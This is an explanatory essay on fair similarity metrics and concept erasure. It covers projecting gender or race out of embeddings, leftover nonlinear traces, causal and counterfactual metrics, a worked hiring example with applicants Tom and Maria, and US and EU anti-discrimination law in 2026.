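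Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe embeddings of 7,500 words associated with men, 7,500 with women and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier at first separated the male from the female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. They also compared ten learned directions with ten hand-picked ones based on word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "mother" and "father". Removing the learned directions cut accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing the hand-picked ones cut it only to 80.7 per cent. Removing only the sensitive directions an expert lists can therefore leave much of the information about group membership in place.

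Repeated projection can also remove too much. In the two-feature example, the second round would project out the only remaining direction, and the metric would put everyone at distance zero. Removing (1, 1) alone would have been enough.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what a projection has to achieve. Let g be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. No linear predictor of g can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss (log loss is one), if and only if

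Cov(x_j, g) = 0 for every feature x_j.

A linear predictor of group membership can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average on every feature. With a convex loss, replacing each person with the average member of their group never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If the group averages are equal, the predictor then gives everyone the same answer, so it was no better than a constant on the original data. If the averages differ on some feature, a small weight on that feature improves on the constant guess.

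The sensitive subspace therefore needs to contain only the mean difference, or k − 1 mean differences for k groups. For Adult, an analyst would replace w_g with the average man's features minus the average woman's. The subspace would still have three dimensions, and the analyst could build it without a regression or a penalty.

This change also solves part of the problem with units. Rescaling a feature multiplies the gap between the group averages and the gap between any two people by the same factor, so two people who differ by exactly the mean difference stay at distance zero.

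LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the method itself, also changes the data as little as possible. For two groups, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ,

where μ is the overall average, δ is the mean difference, and w is the weight vector of a least-squares predictor of the group. In the example, it moves each person along (1, 1) until their score on (1, 0.25) equals the average score. The predictor's weights determine how far each person moves, and the mean difference determines the direction. To turn this into a fair metric, an analyst would measure ordinary distance after the move.

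A single projection along the difference between the group means seems to work about as well in practice as repeated projection. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that it blocked linear prediction of gender about as well as 35 rounds of repeated projection and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### Words that still cluster by gender

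The best-known evidence against removing a gender direction comes from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which studied two ways of debiasing word embeddings. Hard debiasing projects a single gender direction out of every word that is not gendered by definition. Gender-neutral GloVe trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which the user then drops.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women in the original embeddings, leaving out words such as "mother" and "king". They used a clustering algorithm to divide the debiased words into two clusters, without giving it any gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly associated words and tested it on another 4,000.

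| | Clusters match gender, before | Clusters match gender, after | Classifier accuracy, before | Classifier accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A model that screens résumés could learn an association with one of these words and extend it to the others.

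The clustering result mostly shows that the debiasing removed too little, although many people cite it as a failure of linear methods in general. The algorithm, k-means, separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have done at least as well. Ravfogel and colleagues found that 35 rounds of projection reduced the overlap between clusters and gender from 100 to 0.31 per cent, where 100 per cent is a perfect match. Some traces remained, since a profession's original gender leaning still had a correlation of 0.73 with the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male or female, compared with 0.85 before projection.

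### Nonlinear traces in modern embeddings

If a projection gives two groups the same average on every remaining feature, a linear predictor can't tell them apart, but a nonlinear one still might. Suppose one feature remains, and it is normally distributed in both groups with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2. Someone far from the average in either direction is more likely to belong to the group with the larger standard deviation, so a predictor that uses distance from the average has an AUC of 0.70.

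Real embeddings contain many patterns like this. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network could still recover gender from Ravfogel and colleagues' word embeddings with 85 per cent accuracy. Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same data, so an analyst who tried only that one would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

The gap between linear and nonlinear predictors is large in image models too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrities' faces from four models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE). In each of 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, one attribute stood in for the protected attribute and the other for the task. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear predictor of the protected attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new faces,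 the AUC averaged over the pairs was 0.54 to 0.55 for linear predictors and 0.86 to 0.90 for small neural networks. The linear predictors did slightly better than chance because group averages estimated from a sample are slightly wrong.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several erasure methods on language-model embeddings of tweets and biographies. They then tried to recover race or gender with various nonlinear classifiers and used the accuracy of the best one. After the best earlier method was applied to BERT embeddings, that accuracy was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether they had fine-tuned BERT.

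Their own method, Obliviator, brings prediction of the group close to chance. It repeatedly trains small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when the embedding carries no information about the group, while trying to preserve what the task needs. It lost less accuracy on embeddings from Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and DeepSeek (7 billion) than on BERT's. With the DeepSeek embeddings and access to profession labels, it removed gender from biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting profession. The accuracy lost to erasure therefore depends partly on how a model arranges its information, not only on how closely gender and profession are correlated in the world.

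Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce a new representation z that is independent of the group, and a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from z and the group label. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds the embedding perfectly and z is fully independent of the group, z loses only the information about group membership. But the proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group. In any realistic lending data, income, occupation and working hours depend on the group, so no method can both keep them intact and hide the group. In the paper's simulations, small departures from the assumption did only small damage.

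A lender could use the distance between two people's z vectors as a fair metric. This would no longer be a Mahalanobis distance, and it would be much harder to inspect than a list of three directions.

### Traces among people with the same outcome

Even when a projection removes all linear traces of group membership from the population as a whole, traces may remain within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues warn, for example, that gender may still be predictable among nurses even if it isn't across the full dataset. In some of their experiments, they therefore train each round's classifier on members of one randomly chosen profession.

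When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT embeddings of biographies, the root-mean-square gap between men's and women's true positive rates in predicting profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the projected embeddings. The Project baseline also trains on projected data, which may help explain why it left a large gender gap on Adult.

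He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when groups differ in how often they have the outcome. In the Adult data, 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women earn at least $50,000. If a linear score averages 0.7 for high earners and 0.3 for low earners, whatever their gender, then men average 0.42 and women 0.34. If a projection equalises these two overall averages and the score still separates high from low earners, men and women with the same income level must get different average scores.

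In a test on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the protected attribute was whether the X-ray shows a drainage tube, which doctors often use to treat that condition. LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear collapsed-lung detector from 0.907 to 0.731, yet nonlinear predictors could still identify the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. He et al. then removed the mean difference within each diagnosis instead of the overall mean difference. The linear detector's AUC recovered to 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to identify as before (0.767).

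A lender could build a fair metric the same way, by ignoring the mean difference between men and women who repaid and the mean difference between those who did not. The metric would keep any gap between men and women that comes only from their different repayment rates. But this method relies on past outcomes, so if discrimination affected who repaid, it has the same weakness as EXPLORE's income labels.

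### Word-association tests

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* tests learned metrics more directly by checking which associations between words survive. The test uses two sets of target words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career and family words. Each target word's score is its average cosine similarity to one attribute set minus its average similarity to the other, with angles measured using the learned metric. The effect size is the difference between the two target sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the target words. To test significance, the researchers reshuffled the target words between the two sets and counted how often this produced a larger difference.

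Mukherjee and colleagues ran ten such tests, seven for unwanted associations and three for harmless ones, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. A good metric should keep the harmless associations. FACE learned its directions from 1,200 popular baby names, and EXPLORE used its pairs of names and sentiment words. The table shows the effect sizes for the unwanted associations, and † marks those that were still significant at the 5 per cent level.

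| Unwanted association | Ordinary distance | FACE, 3 directions | FACE, 10 | FACE, 50 | EXPLORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names and pleasantness, test A | 1.36† | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.62† |
| Race of names and pleasantness, test B | 1.49† | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Race of names and pleasantness, test C | 1.31† | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gender of names and career or family | 1.69† | 1.24† | 1.13† | 0.53 | 0.25 |
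| Maths or arts and gendered terms | 1.50† | 1.35† | 1.18† | 1.16† | 1.34† |
| Science or arts and gendered terms | 1.05† | 0.72† | 0.84† | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Age and pleasantness | 1.00† | 0.50 | 1.27† | 1.16† | 0.60 |

FACE with 50 directions and EXPLORE each removed five of the seven harmful associations and kept all three harmless ones. Two earlier debiasing methods removed none of the seven. No method removed the link between gendered terms and maths or arts. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding gendered terms to the comparable examples, which could plausibly help because a list of names doesn't contain "he", "she" or "brother".

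"Removed" overstates some of these results. The test sets are small (eight names of each gender in the career test, for example), so a moderate association can easily fail to reach significance. With 50 directions, the association between names and careers still had an effect size of 0.53 and a p-value of 0.08.

Removing more directions did not steadily remove more associations. FACE removed four associations when it projected out 3 directions, three with 10 directions and five with 50. The association with age was stronger after removing 10 or 50 directions than under ordinary distance. This can happen because a projection also removes variation that had been weakening an association.

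### Does a fair metric have to hide group membership?

The projected metric has a good defence against all this evidence, which is that individual fairness doesn't require group membership to be unpredictable. If men and women differ in how much debt they have, and debt is relevant to a loan, the metric should count debt even though it helps predict gender.

The defence is right that the metric should not aim to make group membership unpredictable. If a metric ignored everything that carries information about the group, the Earthmover distance between the groups would be zero, and every individually fair model would satisfy statistical parity. A metric shouldn't force parity on lenders who don't want it, since those who do can impose it directly.

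How well a classifier can predict group membership is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose every woman scores 0 on some feature, every man scores 0.01, and the groups are otherwise identical. A classifier can identify everyone's gender perfectly, yet under an individually fair model with L = 1, the groups' average outcomes can differ by at most 0.01. Some of the nonlinear traces in modern embeddings may be equally harmless.

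A linear projection would not remove some traces of group membership, such as a difference in spread. Suppose the two groups have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a model scores people by their distance from the average, up to a maximum of 1. The model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, but its average score is 0.63 for the first group and 0.80 for the second.

The defence also doesn't justify ignoring exactly one predictive direction. Yurochkin and colleagues make the metric ignore w_g because it captures proxies for gender. If a second regression can still predict gender from the projected data, its direction captures proxies too, and by the same argument the metric should ignore it. Stopping after the first direction requires a reason to think that the remaining features are legitimate, which no measure of prediction can provide.

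The projected metric also sometimes fails by the defence's own standard. On the Adult dataset, it should treat a person listed as a husband as similar to the same person listed as a wife, but the leftover traces still led the Project baseline to classify some people differently when that label changed.

The defence is strongest when FACE is applied to names. Somebody has decided in advance that differences between names should not matter, and the metric can ignore those differences even if "nurse" and "receptionist" stay close together. The two jobs are similar, and a sentiment classifier may have good reason to treat them alike.

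### The cost of removing more directions

Removing more directions also removes information that the task needs. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from 768-dimensional BERT embeddings of biographies. Accuracy in predicting profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent, while the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

Projection has a greater downside when group membership is more strongly associated with the outcome. In an experiment on tweets, the researchers varied the share of positive tweets written in African American English, while keeping the totals for each group and each sentiment equal.

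| Share of positive tweets in African American English | Accuracy, before and after | Gap in true positive rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76%, 75% | 0.19, 0.16 |
| 60% | 78%, 74% | 0.29, 0.22 |
| 70% | 81%, 66% | 0.38, 0.24 |
| 80% | 84%, 67% | 0.45, 0.15 |

The choice of directions matters more than their number. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (18 categories) from BERT, 20 rounds of repeated projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information linearly available. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions to leave none linearly available. In the X-ray test, removing up to two directions, chosen within each diagnosis, reduced a linear detector's accuracy much less than removing the one overall direction did.

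When the traces of group membership are nonlinear, there may be no natural point at which to stop removing dimensions. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained a projection to match the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages, and found that the group gets steadily harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions. An analyst who removes dimensions until every classifier fails to recover the group may have little information left for comparing people.

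### How to decide how many directions to remove

The analyst needs a measurement that rewards removing sensitive differences and penalises removing relevant ones. The test cases for comparing Project and SenSR would serve here too, since they include both pairs of comparable people and pairs of people who deserve different treatment. For each number of directions k, the analyst would then compute

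R(k) = average fair distance between comparable pairs / average fair distance between the other pairs.

Removing a sensitive direction mainly shrinks the numerator of R, whereas removing random directions shrinks both averages by roughly the same proportion and barely changes R. Suppose the averages are 0.6 and 2.0 with one direction removed (R = 0.30), 0.2 and 1.9 with three (R = 0.11), and 0.15 and 1.2 with twenty (R = 0.13). R is lowest with three, so the analyst should stop near there. A classifier might still predict gender at that point, but removing more directions would bring together people whom the judges want to keep apart.

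The analyst should choose the directions on one set of pairs and compute R on another, since directions fitted to particular examples can fail on others, as the expert-chosen names did. It would also be worth reporting the Earthmover distance between groups for each k, overall and among people with similar qualifications. If R never falls much below its value for random directions, the sensitive and relevant differences lie along the same directions, and no linear projection can separate them.

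## Which features may count as legitimate similarity?

In hiring, job-relevant differences between applicants often correlate with gender. Suppose a hospital is recruiting a maintenance engineer. Tom worked 40 hours a week in his last job and has never been out of work. Maria worked 35 hours a week and has a two-year career gap. The job involves long shifts, and the equipment changes every year, so both differences plausibly matter. But the women who applied have, on average, worked shorter hours and taken longer career breaks than the men.

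The hospital's software also scores how assertively each résumé is worded. Tom scores higher than Maria, and men score higher than women on average, but nobody thinks assertive wording matters for repairing a ventilator.

In this example, one standard deviation is 5 hours for weekly hours and 2 years for career gaps, and Tom's wording score is one standard deviation above Maria's. Measured in standard deviations, Tom differs from Maria by (1, −1, 1) in hours, gap and wording. The average man differs from the average woman by (1, −0.5, 1), and a regression that predicts gender gives the features weights in the same proportions. With L = 0.2, three possible metrics limit the difference between Tom's and Maria's chances of an interview as follows.

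| Metric | Distance between Tom and Maria | Largest difference in their chances |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the gender column | 1.73 | 35 percentage points |
| Also project out the gender predictor | 0.47 | 9 points |
| Exempt hours and career gap from the predictor | 1.41 | 28 points |

To exempt hours and career gaps, the hospital fits the gender predictor on the other features and projects out the resulting direction. Wording is the only other feature in this example, so the metric ignores wording and counts hours and career gaps in full. If there were several other features, the metric would ignore only the combination of them that best predicts gender.

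### Legitimacy by correlation

The projected metric brings Tom and Maria close together because their differences resemble those between men and women. The calculation does not depend on whether hours or career gaps matter for the job.

Suppose the hospital also recruits in another city, where men and women work the same hours. The gender predictor there puts no weight on hours, so the distance between Tom and Maria rises from 0.47 to 1.10, although only the other applicants have changed. A feature unrelated to both the job and gender, such as the font size of the résumé, counts in full in both cities.

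Correlation with gender is still a good reason to examine a feature, because any mistake about that feature will mostly affect one group. But the correlation doesn't show that there is a mistake, and projection can make the hospital ignore a difference that matters for the job.

Exempting features avoids this, but somebody has to decide which ones to exempt. A hospital that wanted to keep its current practice could declare every feature job-relevant, including the wording of résumés. Dwork and colleagues wanted an outside body to set the metric because of this same conflict of interest.

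### Units and categories as hidden judgements

After the hospital chooses which features to exempt, it must still decide how much each one counts. With the projected metric's default weights, the choice of units determines how many hours of work are equivalent to a year out of work.

Take a third applicant, Ruth, who worked 35 hours a week like Maria but has a five-year gap. Under the metric that exempts hours and gaps, whether Tom or Ruth is more similar to Maria depends on how the hospital records the data. (Assume that all three differ only in hours and gap once the metric ignores wording.)

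| Scale | Maria to Tom | Maria to Ruth | Closer to Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and years | 5.39 | 3.00 | Ruth |
| Hours and months | 24.5 | 36.0 | Tom |
| Standard deviations of 5 hours and 2 years | 1.41 | 1.50 | Tom |
| Standard deviations of 5 hours and 3 years | 1.20 | 1.00 | Ruth |

Standardising removes the arbitrary choice between months and years, but it makes the metric depend on who else applied. The last row shows what could happen if the hospital advertised to people returning to work. Their longer gaps would raise the standard deviation from two years to three, and Ruth would replace Tom as the person most similar to Maria.

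The distance between two people also depends on how categories are coded. If each previous job title has its own column of zeros and ones, any two people with different titles are 1.41 apart on that feature. A maintenance engineer is then as far from a senior maintenance engineer as from a florist. This is also how far apart Tom and Maria are on hours and gap combined. Merging the two engineering titles reduces their distance to zero. Two people who differ on a yes-or-no feature, such as holding an electrician's licence, are 1 apart if the feature has one column and 1.41 apart if "yes" and "no" each have their own.

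The hospital could make the units irrelevant by converting each feature into its effect on the quality of work. Suppose each extra weekly hour adds 0.02 to an engineer's later performance rating, and each year out of work subtracts 0.05. Maria is then 0.14 from Tom and 0.15 from Ruth. Recording gaps in months would not change these distances, because a month has one-twelfth the effect of a year.

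This is a better source of weights than the identity matrix, but it has the same weakness as a metric fitted to income labels. If supervisors rate women who have taken time off more harshly than their work deserves, career gaps will get too much weight.

### When records are accurate, and when groups are equal

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision ought to depend on from the records used as proxies for them. In the paper's terms, the construct space contains the true qualities and the correct distances between people, while the observed space contains the records. In one of its examples, an employer wants to know how well applicants know the job but observes only their years of experience.

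Friedler and colleagues define fairness as treating people alike when they are close in the construct space. An employer can't observe that space, so it has to make an assumption about it. They formalise two possible ones.

The assumption they call "what you see is what you get" is that the records are accurate. For every pair of people,

|true distance − observed distance| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of true qualities, so the Earthmover distance between them in the construct space is close to zero. It can mean that the groups really are equal in ability. It can also mean that they differ only because of circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school, and that the decision should disregard those differences.

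They prove that a model that gives similar outcomes to people with similar records is fair if the records are accurate. They also prove that a model that gives groups similar outcomes is non-discriminatory if the groups are equal, however badly the records distort the groups' true qualities. Each kind of model can do harm under the other assumption, because treating similar records alike preserves any bias in the records, and equalising outcomes between groups that really differ is unfair to the better-qualified group.

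For Tom and Maria, assuming the records are accurate supports counting hours and gaps in full, which gives 1.41. Wording doesn't count because it doesn't measure anything the hospital wants to know.

If men and women are equally good candidates on average, the average difference between their records must be misleading. The hospital should then compare each applicant with the average for their own gender. Subtracting the average difference, (1, −0.5, 1), from Tom's difference from Maria leaves (0, −0.5, 0), a distance of 0.5. The projected metric gives a similar distance, 0.47.

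However, the two metrics can give different distances between women. If two women differ by (1, −0.5, 1), the projected metric puts them at distance zero, while the group-adjusted metric applies the same correction to both and leaves them 1.5 apart. The assumption that men and women are equal on average gives no reason to ignore differences among women, so it supports the group adjustment and not the projection.

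A defender of the projection could add that pressures such as childcare, which make men's records differ from women's, also explain much of the difference among women's records. This is plausible for career gaps, but it is an extra assumption, and it has to hold for the whole combination of features that the projection ignores.

The two assumptions can also hold for different features. Years out of work might accurately reflect how well both men and women know the latest equipment, while past hours might say little about the hours a woman could work in a job with a nursery on site. Friedler and colleagues mention research showing that some verbal SAT questions functioned differently for African American students. This is evidence against one measure and doesn't show that every school record is wrong.

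Which features are legitimate also depends on what the hospital is trying to measure. Friedler and colleagues describe colleges that select for achievement at the time of application, for innate potential, or for the ability applicants would have shown if their class backgrounds had been equal. A two-year gap is probably relevant if the hospital wants someone who knows the equipment on the first day, but it may hardly matter if the hospital wants the best engineer after a three-month refresher course.

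### Following gender's influence through each feature

Causal methods let an organisation accept some routes by which gender affects a decision and block the others. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

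Whether the overall gap was unfair depends on whether department choice justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues call a feature a resolving variable if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A model has "unresolved discrimination" if the protected attribute can affect its output along a causal path that doesn't pass through a resolving variable.

In the hiring case, suppose longer working hours make people write more assertively, and being a man also has a direct effect:

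wording = 0.6 × (1 if a man, 0 if a woman) + 0.4 × hours + individual variation,

with wording and hours in standard deviations. Men work one standard deviation longer on average, so their wording scores are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 higher. If the hospital accepts hours as a resolving variable, the 0.4 that comes through hours can stay and the direct effect of 0.6 has to go. The difference in wording between Tom and Maria then falls from 1 to 0.4.

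The same calculation works for other choices of resolving variables, if hours and gaps don't affect each other.

| Resolving variables | Distance between Tom and Maria |
|---|---|
| Hours and career gap | 1.47 |
| Hours only | 1.19 |
| Career gap only | 1.00 |
| None | 0.50 |

The table makes the disagreement explicit. Someone who objects to the distance of 1.47 has to argue that hours or gaps should not count, or dispute the equation.

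These corrections require each applicant's gender. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a model without access to the protected attribute can't in general remove its unjustified influence while keeping the justified part. Without it, the hospital would have to drop wording completely, which gives 1.41 again. That loss is harmless here because nobody wants to use wording, but it would matter more for a feature such as a skills test that reflected both knowledge of the job and bias in the questions.

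Kilbertus and colleagues describe two defaults for features that nobody has reviewed. A sceptic treats every path from gender to the decision as a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. Someone with a more benevolent view accepts every path except those through features marked as proxies, such as names. If there are 40 features and time to review only ten, the default covers the other 30 and could matter more than any single review.

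### Comparing people with their counterfactual twins

The last row of the table, which accepts no resolving variables, corresponds to counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if its distribution would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use the person's record to infer the background factors that the causal model does not record directly.
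2. Change the protected attribute and keep those factors fixed.
3. Recompute every feature that the attribute affects, and then the prediction.

According to the causal model in the example, if Maria had been a man, she would have worked 40 hours, had a one-year career gap, and had the same wording score as Tom. The two would then have differed only in career gap, by one year, or half a standard deviation.

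A model satisfies counterfactual fairness if it uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Kusner and colleagues mention versions that allow the protected attribute to affect predictions through some causal paths, which would bring their method closer to that of Kilbertus and colleagues.

They also show how deleting a protected attribute can create unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that uses only car colour overcharges that group. If the relationships are linear, including both race and colour in the insurer's regression can correct for the group's taste in cars and remove the overcharge.

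*Causal Fair Metric* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023) turns this idea into a distance. It requires the distance between a person and their counterfactual twin to be zero, and measures other distances between background factors instead of recorded features. In the simplest case, the result is a Mahalanobis distance that projects out the protected attribute after a causal model transforms the data. This resembles the projected metric, with the causal model replacing the regression that predicts gender.

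The causal model can completely change which features count as legitimate similarity. In an example from Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi's *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025), a man scores 1 for both education and income. If gender affects neither, his female twin has the same scores. If gender affects both and education also affects income, she scores 0 for education and −2 for income, so the ordinary distance between the twins is 4. A causal fair metric would put them at distance zero under either model.

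The same example shows how ordinary distance can count one difference twice. In the second model, if the man's talent for education rises by 0.05, his income score also rises by 0.10, so the ordinary distance is 0.15. Measuring distance by the background factor instead gives 0.05.

### The knowledge that causal metrics need

To use a causal metric, the hospital would need to know which features affect which others, by how much, and that no unrecorded factor affects several features at once. For example, engineers in some industries may work longer hours and write more assertive résumés. If the hospital doesn't record industry, a regression will overstate how much hours affect wording, and the metric will treat too much of the difference in wording as legitimate.

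More data of the same kind may not settle which features are legitimate. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two causal models that produce exactly the same joint distribution of features, outcomes and predictions, so no test that uses only the observed data can tell them apart. In one model, the protected attribute affects the outcome only through a resolving variable, while in the other it also has an unjustified influence on the best prediction.

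Ehyaei and colleagues prove a stronger limit for counterfactual metrics. They give two models that predict the same observational data and the same results for every possible experiment, but assign the same person different counterfactual twins. Learning the right metric therefore requires assumptions about the models' equations, or information about distances from another source.

The researchers tested the second option by training neural networks on labelled distances. On Adult, with a similarity radius of 0.1, the networks correctly classified 94.8 per cent of pairs as inside or outside the radius when trained on exact distances. This fell to 82.2 per cent with yes-or-no labels and 61.9 per cent with triplets. The researchers generated all the labels from a causal model they had assumed, so the results measure how well a network can recover that model's distances, but not whether the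 model is right about people's lives.

Some critics reject changing someone's sex in a causal model while leaving everything else in place. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means as a social status. If people expect women to interrupt their careers for children, that expectation is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, so researchers can't switch it off as a separate mechanism while "sex" stays the same. On this view, "Maria as a man" doesn't describe a definite person. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about social categories in general.

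One reply, from *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), is to use "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws intact and trace a change back to earlier conditions that would have had to be different. This avoids assuming that each causal path can change independently, but a hospital would still need a causal model. Kilbertus and colleagues more practically suggest studying changes to proxies, as investigators do with names in correspondence studies, so that nobody has to decide what Maria would have been like as a man.

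The objection is strong against metrics that depend on an exact counterfactual twin. It is weaker against using causal graphs to organise the argument about which features justify a difference, because people can debate whether a career gap should count without imagining Maria as a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also apply the objection to talk of proxies and to the usual interpretation of audit studies, so avoiding causal language doesn't exempt the projected metric.

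### Lending and *Black Loans Matter*

American lenders face the same question because income, debt and address all correlate with race. *Black Loans Matter* cites a 2019 study by Bartlett and colleagues of 3.2 million mortgage applications and 10 million refinancing applications. Lenders rejected more than 60 per cent of Latino and African American applicants, compared with 47.6 per cent of everyone else. Latino and African American borrowers also paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more for purchase mortgages and 3.6 more for refinancing, a total of $765 million a year. Algorithmic lenders charged them smaller premiums of 5.3 basis points for purchase mortgages and 2.0 for refinancing.

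*Black Loans Matter* proposes to fit a predictor of race, project out its direction and train lending models with the resulting metric. Its case rests on a hypothetical lender that accepts half of all Black applicants and half of all white applicants. The lender accepts 80 per cent of one type of Black applicant and 20 per cent of the other, compared with 60 and 40 per cent of the corresponding types of white applicant. The overall rates match if the types are equally common, but people who differ only in race get very different treatment.

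This is a good argument for comparing individuals, but it doesn't justify ignoring everything that predicts race. To explain how its method would detect discrimination by ZIP code, *Black Loans Matter* supposes that the metric treats people with similar household incomes as similar wherever they live. This example keeps household income in the metric, but the projected metric would ignore part of it, because income also helps predict race. The paper's only experiment uses the Adult census data, so it can't show how ignoring part of income would affect defaults or who gets a loan.

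### The legal position in late 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an organisation treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group much more than others. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both in employment. An employer can defend a rule that disadvantages women by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would serve the employer's purpose but which the employer refuses to adopt.

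Business necessity plays roughly the same role in law as a resolving variable does in a causal graph. The hospital would have to show that career gaps matter for maintaining its equipment, and Maria could reply that a short practical test would measure the same knowledge directly. Neither argument affects the projected metric, which removes part of the difference in career gaps whether or not the hospital can prove that they matter.

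On 23 April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the consumer law organisation NCLC. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so this one doesn't remove the statute's business-necessity test.

Lending rules have changed more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Disparate-impact claims remain possible for many mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws haven't changed (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). A lender may therefore have to justify using an applicant's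 address for a mortgage but not, under federal rules, for a car loan. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's interpretation.

The ban on disparate treatment still creates a problem for the group-adjusted metric. Comparing Maria only with other women uses her gender to evaluate her, and Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by sex or race. The projected metric uses gender to find the direction it removes, but applies the same formula to everyone. That probably makes it easier to defend in court, even though the assumption that groups are equal supports the group adjustment better.

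The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring and credit tools, process sensitive "special categories" of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

The conditions are strict. The organisation must be unable to achieve the purpose with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Ethnic origin is a special category, but gender is not, so the hospital would rely on ordinary data protection law to use Maria's gender.

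A projected metric fits these conditions fairly well, because an employer could delete the data on ethnic origin after fitting the predictor. A metric that adjusts every record by ethnic group would need each new applicant's ethnic origin, which would be harder to justify as strictly necessary. The ban on sharing the data also complicates an independent audit, since an outside auditor couldn't simply take a copy.

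European equality law, not Article 4a of the AI Act, governs which features are legitimate. It allows a neutral criterion that disadvantages women if the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### How to settle a dispute over one feature

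The hospital could find out whether career gaps matter by giving every applicant a practical test on current equipment, marked by examiners who don't know the applicants' gender or work history. It should also check that the test predicts how well engineers do the job, because a bad test would be another doubtful measure.

| Result | Treatment of career gaps in the metric |
|---|---|
| People with and without gaps do equally well | Ignore gaps for everyone |
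| Gaps reduce scores equally for men and women | Count gaps in proportion to the loss, or use the test instead |
| Gaps reduce men's scores but not women's | Use the test instead |

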